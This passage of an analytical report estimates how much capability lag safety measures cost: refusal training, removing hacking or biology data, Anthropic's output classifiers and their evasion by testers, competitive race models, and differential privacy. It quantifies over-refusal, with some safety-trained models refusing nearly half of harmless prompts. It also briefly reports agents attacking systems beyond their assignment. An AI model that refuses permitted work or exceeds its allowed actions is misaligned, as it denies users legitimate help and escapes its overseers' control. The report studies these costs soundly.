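|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 8 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 0 | 0 | 6 | 59.3 |
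| STAR-1 | 30 | 24 | 51 | 94.3 |
| R1-ACT | 39 | 35 | 73 | 78.8 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61 | 44 | 89 | 97.1 |
| SAVeR2, no harmless examples | 42 | 36 | 65 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR2, with harmless examples | 10 | 18 | 39 | 96.0 |

Safer models generally refused more harmless requests, but how many more varied widely. R1-ACT was less safe than STAR-1 and still refused more harmless requests. Training on harmless requests that look harmful cut SAVeR2's average rate of mistaken refusals from 48 to 22 percent and lowered its safety by three points. The model without refusal training had a much lower rate of mistaken refusals, 5 percent.

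The table also qualifies the earlier result that SAVeR2 barely reduces reasoning ability. The 7-billion-parameter model with those reasoning scores has the same safety scores as the version trained without harmless examples, so it seems to be the version that refuses almost half of the harmless prompts in these tests.

The rates also depend on the setup. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the same kinds of data and found that it refused 51 percent of safe XSTest prompts after STAR-1 and 19 percent after R1-ACT, which reverses the order in the table. They also show that very little training can cause over-refusal. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe answers from 38 to 89 percent, but the model then refused 48 percent of XSTest's safe prompts. After training on ten harmful examples from R1-ACT, it refused 56 percent, about three times the rate with the full set, which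 includes harmless requests. These figures are not a guide to commercial assistants, which have far more varied training.

Over-refusal is hard to convert into years of lost progress, because unconstrained models never had to learn to accept harmless requests. A model that accepts 90 percent of XSTest's safe prompts scores worse on this measure than a raw language model from 2019, which refuses nothing. The formula would therefore date the newer model to before the first chatbot, regardless of the quality of its answers.

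Counting each refusal as a wrong answer converts refusals into a time lag. If a model scores s on the questions it answers and refuses a share r of all questions, its overall score is (1 − r) · s. An s1.1-32B that refused a tenth of GPQA's questions would score 52.7 percent instead of 58.6, a lag of about a month and a half by the earlier calculation. But r depends on who is asking. If one request in a hundred resembles the harmless prompts in XSTest, a model that refuses a tenth of those refuses one request in a thousand. A toxicologist, who would ask such questions more often, might get several refusals a day.

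An over-cautious model also differs from an older one in that it refuses a few questions and gives its best answer to the rest, while an older model answers many questions less well. Users can often get the over-cautious model's best answer to a refused question by rephrasing it, but rephrasing won't give an older model knowledge it lacks. A developer comparing safety methods will therefore learn more from two separate figures, the lag on questions the model answers and the refusal rate on requests from its own users.

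## Safeguards aimed at dangerous abilities

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that it may still be able to fulfil. Some developers instead try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model, or put separate filters around the model. These safeguards target a narrow field, such as hacking or biological weapons, so in principle they should not affect other abilities.

### Hacking material removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

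Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI launched on 23 October 2026, is the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company attributes some of the ability to security-related text in the general training data and some to security tasks among the problems the model practised on. Moonshot removed both from the released version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

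To measure the effect, Moonshot used an internal test built on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets three attempts to turn each flaw into a working exploit. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, including scores for two other models that Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved | s(C − D) |
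|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | −0.69 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 1.79 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5 | 2.25 |

Removing the data cost 9.5 of the 57.2 points that separate K3 from the uncut K3.1 Pro, or about a sixth of the gain. Fortune (2026) covered K3's launch on 16 July, 99 days before K3.1 Pro came out. If progress was even over that time, the loss is equivalent to

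9.5 / 57.2 × 99 days ≈ 16 days

This estimate is probably too low, because a point near the top of a percentage scale represents more ability than a point in the middle. The released model failed 19 percent of the tasks, twice the uncut model's 9.5 percent. The S-shaped formula behind Epoch AI's index accounts for this by converting each score into s(C − D), the model's ability relative to the test's difficulty. On that scale, the cut removed 0.80 of a gain of 2.95, or 27 percent, equivalent to 27 days.

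Allowing three attempts also makes the loss look smaller than it is. If the attempts were independent, the single-attempt success rates would be about 13 percent for K3, 43 percent for the released model and 54 percent for the uncut model. The same calculation then gives 28 days.

Two to four weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate, but only at Moonshot's own pace over those three months, which was extremely fast. The estimate also covers only part of the model's lag behind the frontier in hacking. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so most of its lag probably has other causes.

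### Intended and unintended losses

Moonshot wanted this lag, whereas developers who train for privacy or for resistance to attack would avoid the resulting lag if they could. When a safeguard is meant to remove an ability, a lag in that ability measures the safeguard's benefit, so a longer lag is better. Only losses in other abilities count toward the safety tax.

A general capability index can't separate the intended loss of dangerous abilities from unintended losses in other abilities. If hacking tests made up a tenth of an index, a drop of 9.5 points on those tests would lower the average by almost a point. Converting that point into months of lost progress would count the safeguard's success as an unintended loss.

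The distinction is less clear in practice because the same ability often has good and bad uses. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Those teams lose the same 9.5 points as attackers. A developer that releases open weights cannot give the ability to defenders while withholding it from attackers.

The benefit also depends on what else attackers can use. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also an open model, solves 85.7 percent of the tasks by Moonshot's count, and Moonshot's uncut version solves 90.5 percent. Releasing the cut version instead therefore lowered the best score among these open models by 4.8 points rather than 9.5. By the two methods above, that is equivalent to 8 to 16 days.

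Any unintended losses would most likely show up in ordinary programming, which draws on many of the same skills. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2 percent, compared with 55.95 percent for K3. Its general lag at release was 64 days by Raschka's count, shorter than K3's 95.

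These results rule out a collapse in coding ability but not a smaller loss. The released model had far more training than K3, and the gains from that training could easily hide a loss of a few points. Moonshot has the checkpoint that kept the security data, and running it on the same coding tests would give a more informative comparison.

### The existing gap in hacking ability

Open-weight models were already well behind closed ones in hacking before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. Barry found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about where closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* dates this estimate to 16 October 2026, a week before Moonshot's release.

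The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter gap in the summer. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so their figures don't show that the gap widened again between the summer and October.

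The delay of two to four weeks from Moonshot's safeguard is small compared with the six or seven months by which open models trail the frontier in hacking. If removing security data affected other open models similarly, it would lengthen their lag by roughly a tenth. The ordinary disadvantages of open developers hold back freely available hacking ability far more than the safeguard does.

A lag in a dangerous ability also doesn't show whether the remaining ability is enough to do harm. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, then more than six months behind the frontier, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 per exploit. To prevent a particular kind of harm, a developer needs to know whether the model passes a fixed threshold.

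### Filtering biology out of pretraining

Moonshot made its cut after K3 had finished pretraining, and general coding practice alone raised the model's score from 33 to 81 percent. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dangerous material before training began, to test whether a model that never reads about biological weapons stays ignorant of them even if someone later tries to retrain it.

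Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a large model would be expensive, so the filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two such terms stay in the training data. This clears about 92 percent of documents at almost no cost.
2. A small text classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a set threshold are removed.

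The classifier used about 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. With effective compute growing sixfold a year, the formula for a compute multiplier turns this into

ln 1.0083 / ln 6 ≈ 0.0046 years

or less than two days.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter removed every document that the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 percent of the main training data and 9.4 percent of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed from that final set to 5.0 percent, because it classified nearly half of the blocklisted documents as harmless. To keep the comparison fair, the team replaced removed documents with approved ones on related subjects and trained all the models on the same number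 of tokens.

The researchers measured the targeted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent right on the original test, when guessing should get 25, so they used two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other has the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

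On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the first, they also scored below the unfiltered model, but a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model did slightly better. Filtering was much harder to undo by retraining. It withstood up to 300 million tokens of biology text related to the targeted knowledge, more than ten times as much as the competing methods did. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the competing methods but not the filtering.

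A score at chance in the targeted domain can't be matched to a date, because even the earliest language models could get that score by guessing. The lag in that domain is therefore longer than the history of language models, which is the largest benefit this measure can show.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on general tests, which covered everyday physical reasoning, reading, likely continuations of a text, and 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They left virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology out of that general score, though a side effect is most likely in these subjects. They tested the two biology subjects separately, but excluded virology and medical genetics because those overlap too much with the targeted knowledge. A vaccine researcher might therefore notice a loss that the general scores don't show.

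The models were also small and deliberately undertrained. Each took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, a fourteenth of VaultGemma's total, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the original WMDP-Bio. A frontier model can infer facts it has never read, so the same filter might remove less of its dangerous ability. The filter might also set a frontier developer back further if good scientific text is scarce and the blocklist removes a lot of it.

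The contrast with K3.1 Pro probably reflects the kind of ability as much as the timing. WMDP-Bio mainly tests whether a model knows particular facts, and a filter can find the documents that contain them. Writing an exploit requires programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. If that is right, filtering data will produce long intended lags with little loss of other abilities when the danger comes from specialised knowledge, but only short lags when it comes from a general skill.

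### Filters around a finished model

A company that runs its model as a service can check conversations instead of changing the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a system. Its staff wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as explanations of how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model then generated many example conversations of each kind, which the company used to train two classifiers. One checks what the user types, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

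In automated tests, the system refused more than 95 percent of attempts to extract forbidden information, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It needed 23.7 percent more computation to answer questions and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

The extra computation doesn't lower the model's scores, so it causes no capability lag in the strict sense. It makes each answer more expensive. At the rates of decline cited earlier, fivefold to thirteenfold a year, falling prices make up for an overhead of 23.7 percent in

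ln 1.237 / ln 13 ≈ 0.083 years to ln 1.237 / ln 5 ≈ 0.132 years

or 30 to 48 days.

A year later, Anthropic had almost eliminated this extra computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads question and answer together. This halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but took 50 percent more computation. They then reduced the computation in two steps.

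A smaller classifier first checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10 percent, to the larger classifier. The smaller classifier costs a third as much per conversation, so the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times that of running the larger one on every conversation. Together with this change, newer models and more efficient software cut the cost by a factor of 5.4 in total.

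The second step replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computation. It reduced the system's computation by about another factor of eight, for a total reduction of more than fortyfold.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's compute use with that of earlier classifiers, so its overhead relative to the guarded model has to be estimated. If the original system added 23.7 percent, the single classifier added about 36 percent (1.5 × 23.7), and the new system, at a fortieth of that, adds about 0.9 percent. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models and a percentage overhead depends on how much compute the guarded model uses.

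| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation per answer | 23.7 percent | about 0.9 percent |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Time for falling prices to offset the computation | 30 to 48 days | 1 to 2 days |

Protection did not suffer in the final system, which had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses after testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the successive systems. Nobody got the final system to answer all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the paid testing programme got the intermediate version to do so, with considerable effort.

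A refusal rate of 0.05 percent would lower a score of 60 percent by only 0.03 percentage points. Chemists and biologists probably see most of the mistaken refusals, though, because the classifiers look for content related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

These filters can also set back the attackers who get past them. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA's science questions under the conditions that two attacks on the older system required. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32.3 percent with the other. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had scored about 50 percent in March 2024, fourteen months before Opus 4 came out, and the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored higher than 32.3 percent. A successful attacker would therefore have been using, in effect, a model one to two years out of date. This benefit is less reliable than the others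 because the loss varied so much between the two attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A model sold both with and without such filters provides a natural experiment for measuring their effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos lacks those safeguards, and only authorised organisations can use it.

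Because both use the same underlying model, any difference between their scores on the same test, beyond chance, must come from the safeguards. A lower score for Fable would be intended on tests of hacking or dangerous biology, but an unwanted loss on tests of mathematics, law or ordinary programming. Comparing the two avoids the problem with K3.1 Pro's coding scores, where additional training could have hidden a loss.

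The usual formula for converting such a difference into time can miss it completely. Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on the index that Raschka used in December 2026. Assuming no earlier unconstrained model had reached its level, the first to do so was Mythos 5.2, which came out on the same day. The formula then gives a lag of zero, however many points the safeguards take off Fable's score, as long as Fable still beats every older model. For a constrained model at the frontier, it is better to divide the difference by the frontier's average pace. If Mythos were two points ahead on Epoch AI's general index, for instance, the average pace of 14 points a year would give a lag of about seven weeks.

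Anthropic charges the same price for Fable and Mythos, $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. If the company passed on an overhead of 23.7 percent in full, output from Fable would cost over $9 more per million tokens than output from Mythos.

Offering two versions also reduces the burden on legitimate users, an option Moonshot did not have with open weights. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and the safeguards need not slow their work once Anthropic has approved them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for models trained on filtered data. Such a model can still use specialised text that it is given, so a company could connect it to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only. Under either arrangement, the unintended loss falls mainly on legitimate users without approved access,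 such as independent security researchers and students.

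## How a lag affects the decision to adopt a constraint

A developer that is m months ahead of its nearest rival can adopt a constraint with a lag of L months and stay in front, as long as L is smaller than m. If the rival adopts a constraint too and loses L′ months, the lead becomes

m − L + L′

A constraint that sets everyone back equally therefore leaves the order unchanged, even if it slows the whole field.

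### How much today's leads would pay for

The leading models are separated by short leads. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index. At the frontier's average pace, two points is about seven weeks of progress. A lead of that size would be enough to absorb the two to four weeks of hacking ability that Moonshot gave up by removing security data. It might also absorb the lag from careful refusal training, but not the almost six years by which VaultGemma trails. Closed models led the best open-weight ones by about three months in December 2026, which would absorb only a slightly longer lag.

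The lead also has to be in an ability that customers want. GPT-6 Astra trailed in software engineering, so OpenAI had no lead there to give up in exchange for a constraint that would have made the model worse at programming.

A lag that keeps growing eventually uses up any lead. The hypothetical ban on long step-by-step reasoning described earlier would add about seven months of lag a year, so it would use up a two-point lead in three months.

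Computing power can matter more than a lead in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States leads China in AI research by a few months, but that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computation of a Chinese counterpart. With equally good algorithms, that laboratory could adopt a constraint with a compute multiplier of 3.5 and still match its rival. If effective compute grows sixfold each year, that multiplier equals about eight months of progress. Parrack also estimates that the extra computation makes research about 1.9 times as fast. A laboratory that gave up three months of its lead would then gain 0.9 months on its rival every month and recover the loss in a little over three months. These advantages would not offset private pretraining, whose multiplier appears to be in the hundreds or thousands.

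Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turns the comparison of lead and lag into a rule for models that could replace the company's research staff or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", which the rule does not define in months. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match them, and to delay until it can.

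The company's older policy had no such condition and committed Anthropic to pause if the required safeguards were not ready in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic says it changed the policy because if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

### Customers, laws and accidents

Leike's argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* covers the case where m is zero. If several companies have equally capable base models, any performance tax gives customers a reason to leave. He thinks even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can switch easily. At the rates prices have been falling, 10 percent is only two to three weeks of progress. A company would lose fewer customers to the same lag if switching were harder, for instance because customers had built and tested their own software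 around its model.

Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike cautions that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, which may have mattered more than its looser rules.

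Many customers don't need the best model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects Claude Fable 5.2 to be no noticeably better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Fable 5.2's price is already not justified for many tasks. They therefore built their benchmark around fields where they think top models matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. A developer whose models lagged by several months would lose more customers in those fields than among people who want help writing letters.

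These are judgements by close observers, not measurements of demand. The best models are still not good enough for harder work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Customers with such tasks have reason to want every month of progress.

Regulation affects the decision through L′ in the formula, because a legal requirement also binds rivals. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models' risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Measures like these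 take staff time but need not lower a model's scores, so they are weak evidence of whether companies would accept a long lag.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also distinguishes measures a company can take alone from those it can't. Anthropic is committing on its own to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In his plan, limits on the rate of progress, which would delay capability progress far more, depend on coordination among companies and then among governments.

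Accidents can also cost a developer time. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have cost OpenAI weeks to months. If a constraint lowers the chance of a setback by p, and a setback lasts S months, the constraint saves time on average when

L < p · S

A hypothetical constraint that makes a three-month setback 20 percentage points less likely is worth a lag of up to 0.6 months, or about 18 days. Legal liability raises this limit, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes will accept a longer lag to prevent it.

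### Races between developers

The comparison of lead and lag treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let every developer react to the others. In their model, each player buys computation at a price r per unit and splits it between safety (X_s) and performance (X_p), which produce

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, s is safety, A and B set how productive the spending is, and α and β set how quickly the results grow with more computation. The parameter θ represents the safety tax. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

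A player's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, q = p / (sum of all players' p). Its odds of not causing a disaster are s to 1, so its probability of not causing one is s / (1 + s). In the main version of the model, any player can cause a disaster that hurts everyone, and multiplying these probabilities together gives σ, the chance that nobody does. Each player then chooses its spending to maximise

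σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (X_s + X_p)

where winning is worth 1 and a disaster costs the player d. Liability would raise d, although in the model everyone pays for a disaster whoever caused it.

A small loss of performance only slightly lowers a player's chance of winning this race. If two players are otherwise equal and one accepts a constraint that lowers its performance by 10 percent, that player still wins with probability 0.9 / 1.9, or 47 percent. In a market where every customer moves to the best product, the same loss would leave it with no customers. Much of the disagreement about whether safety can survive competition is about which of these cases is more realistic.

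Cheaper computation can make the race safer or more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues find that when the players are identical, a lower price raises safety if θ is below α/β and reduces it if θ is above. To see why, suppose that a player doubles both kinds of spending. Its safety is then multiplied by

2^(α − θβ)

If α, β and θ are all 0.5, safety rises by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5 instead, safety falls by 16 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values and found no exceptions to the rule, but they did not prove it.

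They also find that a large enough subsidy to one player brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because that player is so far ahead that it can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy can raise that chance. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, warns that safety can be especially poor when one player has only a small advantage, since those behind may give up safety to catch up. So a lead of seven weeks might let the leader accept a constraint but also give its rivals a reason to drop theirs.

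Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

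The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. The opponent's choices mattered more. In the researchers' fullest statistical model, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often. The evidence for this second effect is weaker, because it was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the researchers had not planned to test it. The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

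A shared danger can restrain both sides. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at each moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

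Take the simple case where that risk is a constant rate λ per year. Let r be the firms' discount rate and h the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. Starting level with each other and with safety, the value of racing forever, relative to current profit, is 1 / (r − h + λ). If they instead keep pace with safety research, it is 1 / (r − gh). Keeping pace is worth more to both when

λ > (1 − g) · h

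If racing raises profits by 10 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, both firms are better off slowing down only if the risk exceeds 5 percent a year. That is a very high risk for everyone else, whose losses the firms in this model ignore.

Even above that level the firms may keep racing, because racing and restraint can each sustain themselves at intermediate risk, while only restraint can at high risk. The leader then develops up to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, deliberately giving up its lead. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, since a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

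*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three influences on the race: how heavily laboratories discount the future, the risk they impose on others, and the contest for first place. Comparing a lead with a lag accounts only for the contest for first place.

### When the tax changes as models improve

The analysis so far has treated the burden of a constraint as fixed, but the safety work a system needs can vary with its capability. Engineers can solve some problems once and then reuse the solution with little effort, as they did with error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Other problems need work for as long as the technology improves, as in computer security, where new software brings new weaknesses. Many need a lot of work at first and a little indefinitely after that.

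A one-off burden delays a developer once, while a continuing burden keeps the lag constant, or makes it grow if the burden rises with capability. The largest lag may matter more than the average, because a developer has to stay competitive throughout. Suppose a method's compute multiplier is 1.1 for today's models, rises to 4 for a difficult generation, and settles at 1.2 once researchers have solved the main problem. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, the lag goes from 19 days to over nine months and then back to 37 days. A developer with a two-month lead would stay ahead in the first and last stages but fall behind in the middle one, unless its rivals faced the same burden.

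Leike applies similar reasoning to alignment research done by AI systems, where even a large tax may cause only a short lag because it applies to a small part of the work. Suppose the research for a new model would cost 1 percent as much as developing the model, and safety constraints add a 1,000 percent tax. The research would then cost 11 percent as much as development, which a developer with a fixed budget could absorb by accepting a lag of about three weeks.

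This works only if the tax does not compound from one generation to the next. If the work for the following model carried a second 1,000 percent tax on top of the first, it would cost 121 percent as much as developing the model itself (1% × 11 × 11). Smaller taxes can also compound. A multiplier of 1.1 gives a lag of 19 days if it applies afresh to each generation, but if it compounds, it reaches 2.6 after ten generations and the lag grows to more than six months.

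Leike also considers a single research effort that solves alignment for all later systems. In that case, the tax matters only if it pushes the total cost above what people can raise in time. He concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for such research. But in his first example, a hundredfold cost would make alignment work about as expensive as the rest of development.

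### A limited budget for safety

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes how a developer might choose among constraints. The developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, so it picks the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can either invent measures that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more.

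The model fits a developer that cares about the risks but is under pressure, for example because it thinks a competitor a year behind catching up would be disastrous. One of Redwood Research's measures of usefulness is the developer's speed of progress, which can be converted directly into a lag. Safety measures that slow a developer by 20 percent set it back by another 0.2 years every year. A competitor one year behind and moving at the developer's original speed would need five years to catch up.

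It can also fit a developer that cares less but will make concessions up to some total cost, perhaps to keep valued staff from leaving. The staff can then choose the measures they think reduce risk most for that cost.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other priorities. A company that wants to satisfy a regulator, the public or its poorly informed employees will choose the measure that satisfies them at the lowest cost, and that measure may do little for safety. Its lag can then matter less than how easy it is to explain and verify. A law limiting the total risk a company may impose would restore the incentive to choose efficiently, but Redwood Research thinks such a law is unlikely to work because the risk assessments would be inaccurate.

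The decision to adopt a constraint depends on how much it delays capability progress and how much harm it prevents. The lag measures only the delay, and two constraints with the same three-month lag can differ enormously in how much harm they prevent.

### Reserving costly safeguards for dangerous tasks

The usual claim that an expensive safety method can't survive competition assumes that every task pays for it. A developer could instead apply the method only to the small share of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of a task by k and applies to a fraction f of tasks, the average cost is multiplied by

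1 + f · (k − 1)

The table assumes that all tasks cost the same without the safeguard. Its last column shows how long prices would take to fall enough to offset the overhead, if they fall fivefold to thirteenfold a year.

| Share of tasks | Cost of a protected task | Average overhead | Time to offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 100 times normal | 9.9 percent | 13 to 21 days |
| 1 percent | 10 times normal | 9 percent | 12 to 20 days |
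| 1 percent | 100 times normal | 99 percent | 3 to 5 months |
| 10 percent | 10 times normal | 90 percent | 3 to 5 months |

Selective use therefore answers much of the objection, but limiting a safeguard to under 1 percent of tasks doesn't always keep the overhead low enough. A safeguard that makes a task a hundred times as expensive nearly doubles the average cost when it is used on 1 percent of tasks. Even the overheads of 9 or 10 percent are close to the level that Leike thought might be prohibitive. The developer can offset some of the cost by charging more for the protected tasks, as long as customers can't take those tasks to a cheaper rival.

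The developer also needs a way to recognise the dangerous tasks. Suppose that one task in a thousand is dangerous and the screening program mistakenly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones as well. About 1.1 percent of tasks then get the treatment that uses a hundred times the compute, and the overhead rises from 9.9 percent to 109 percent. Anthropic's newer filters also use a first check that takes little compute to limit how often the second stage runs, although that second stage uses far less than a hundred times the compute of an ordinary answer.

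Some dangers aren't apparent from the task an AI is given. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment. A developer who only sorted assignments by how dangerous they looked could have missed this. To prevent the attack, the developer would have had to monitor the agents' individual actions and stop dangerous ones before they took effect.

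A constraint built into a model's weights is harder to use selectively. Nobody can switch on private training for a single question, so the developer has to train a second model and send sensitive work to it. The lag then affects only that work, but the developer pays for two models.

### Where organisations have adopted differential privacy

Organisations have adopted differential privacy mainly for narrow uses. The US Census Bureau used it to publish 2020 census results, with a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts. Apple has used it since 2016 to learn, for example, which emoji are popular without collecting reliable information about any one person. In 2023 Zheng Xu and colleagues reported that Google had trained and deployed more than twenty language models with differential privacy for Gboard, its phone keyboard. They also reported that Google would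 require a privacy guarantee for all of Gboard's future neural language models.

None of the organisations behind these uses had to give up five years of general ability to get the guarantee. Their data come from very large numbers of people, which dilutes the noise, and their results are simple, such as a count or a guess at the next word. They also had strong reasons to protect the people involved. American law forbids the Census Bureau to publish information that identifies individuals, and a phone keyboard handles private messages and passwords.

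Whether a five-year lag is acceptable depends on the alternative. If a hospital may not train on its patients' records without a privacy guarantee, it can't use an unconstrained model trained on them. It can choose either a private model trained on the records or a better general model that wasn't.

The eye-scan tests described earlier show that a hospital that can't use ordinary fine-tuning can gain a lot from private fine-tuning. The general model pretrained on web images did no better than guessing, while a smaller network fine-tuned privately on eye scans did almost as well as one fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

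Private fine-tuning can fail to add any measurable knowledge, as Ramesh and colleagues found with GPT-J. In that case, a hospital would do better with a current model that was not trained on its records.

A hospital may be able to let a current model read a patient's record while answering a question, without training on it. This keeps the record out of the model's weights. If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, the record never leaves the building, and the hospital would be using an open-weight model, with a lag of months instead of years. Private training has an advantage over this only when the useful knowledge lies in patterns across thousands of patients, which a model can't find by reading one record at a time.

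VaultGemma is harder to justify on these grounds. Google trained it on the same data as an ordinary Gemma model, so the privacy guarantee did not let Google use any new data. Customers can choose the far more capable Gemma 3 1B instead, so they will accept VaultGemma's lag only if they value the guarantee itself.
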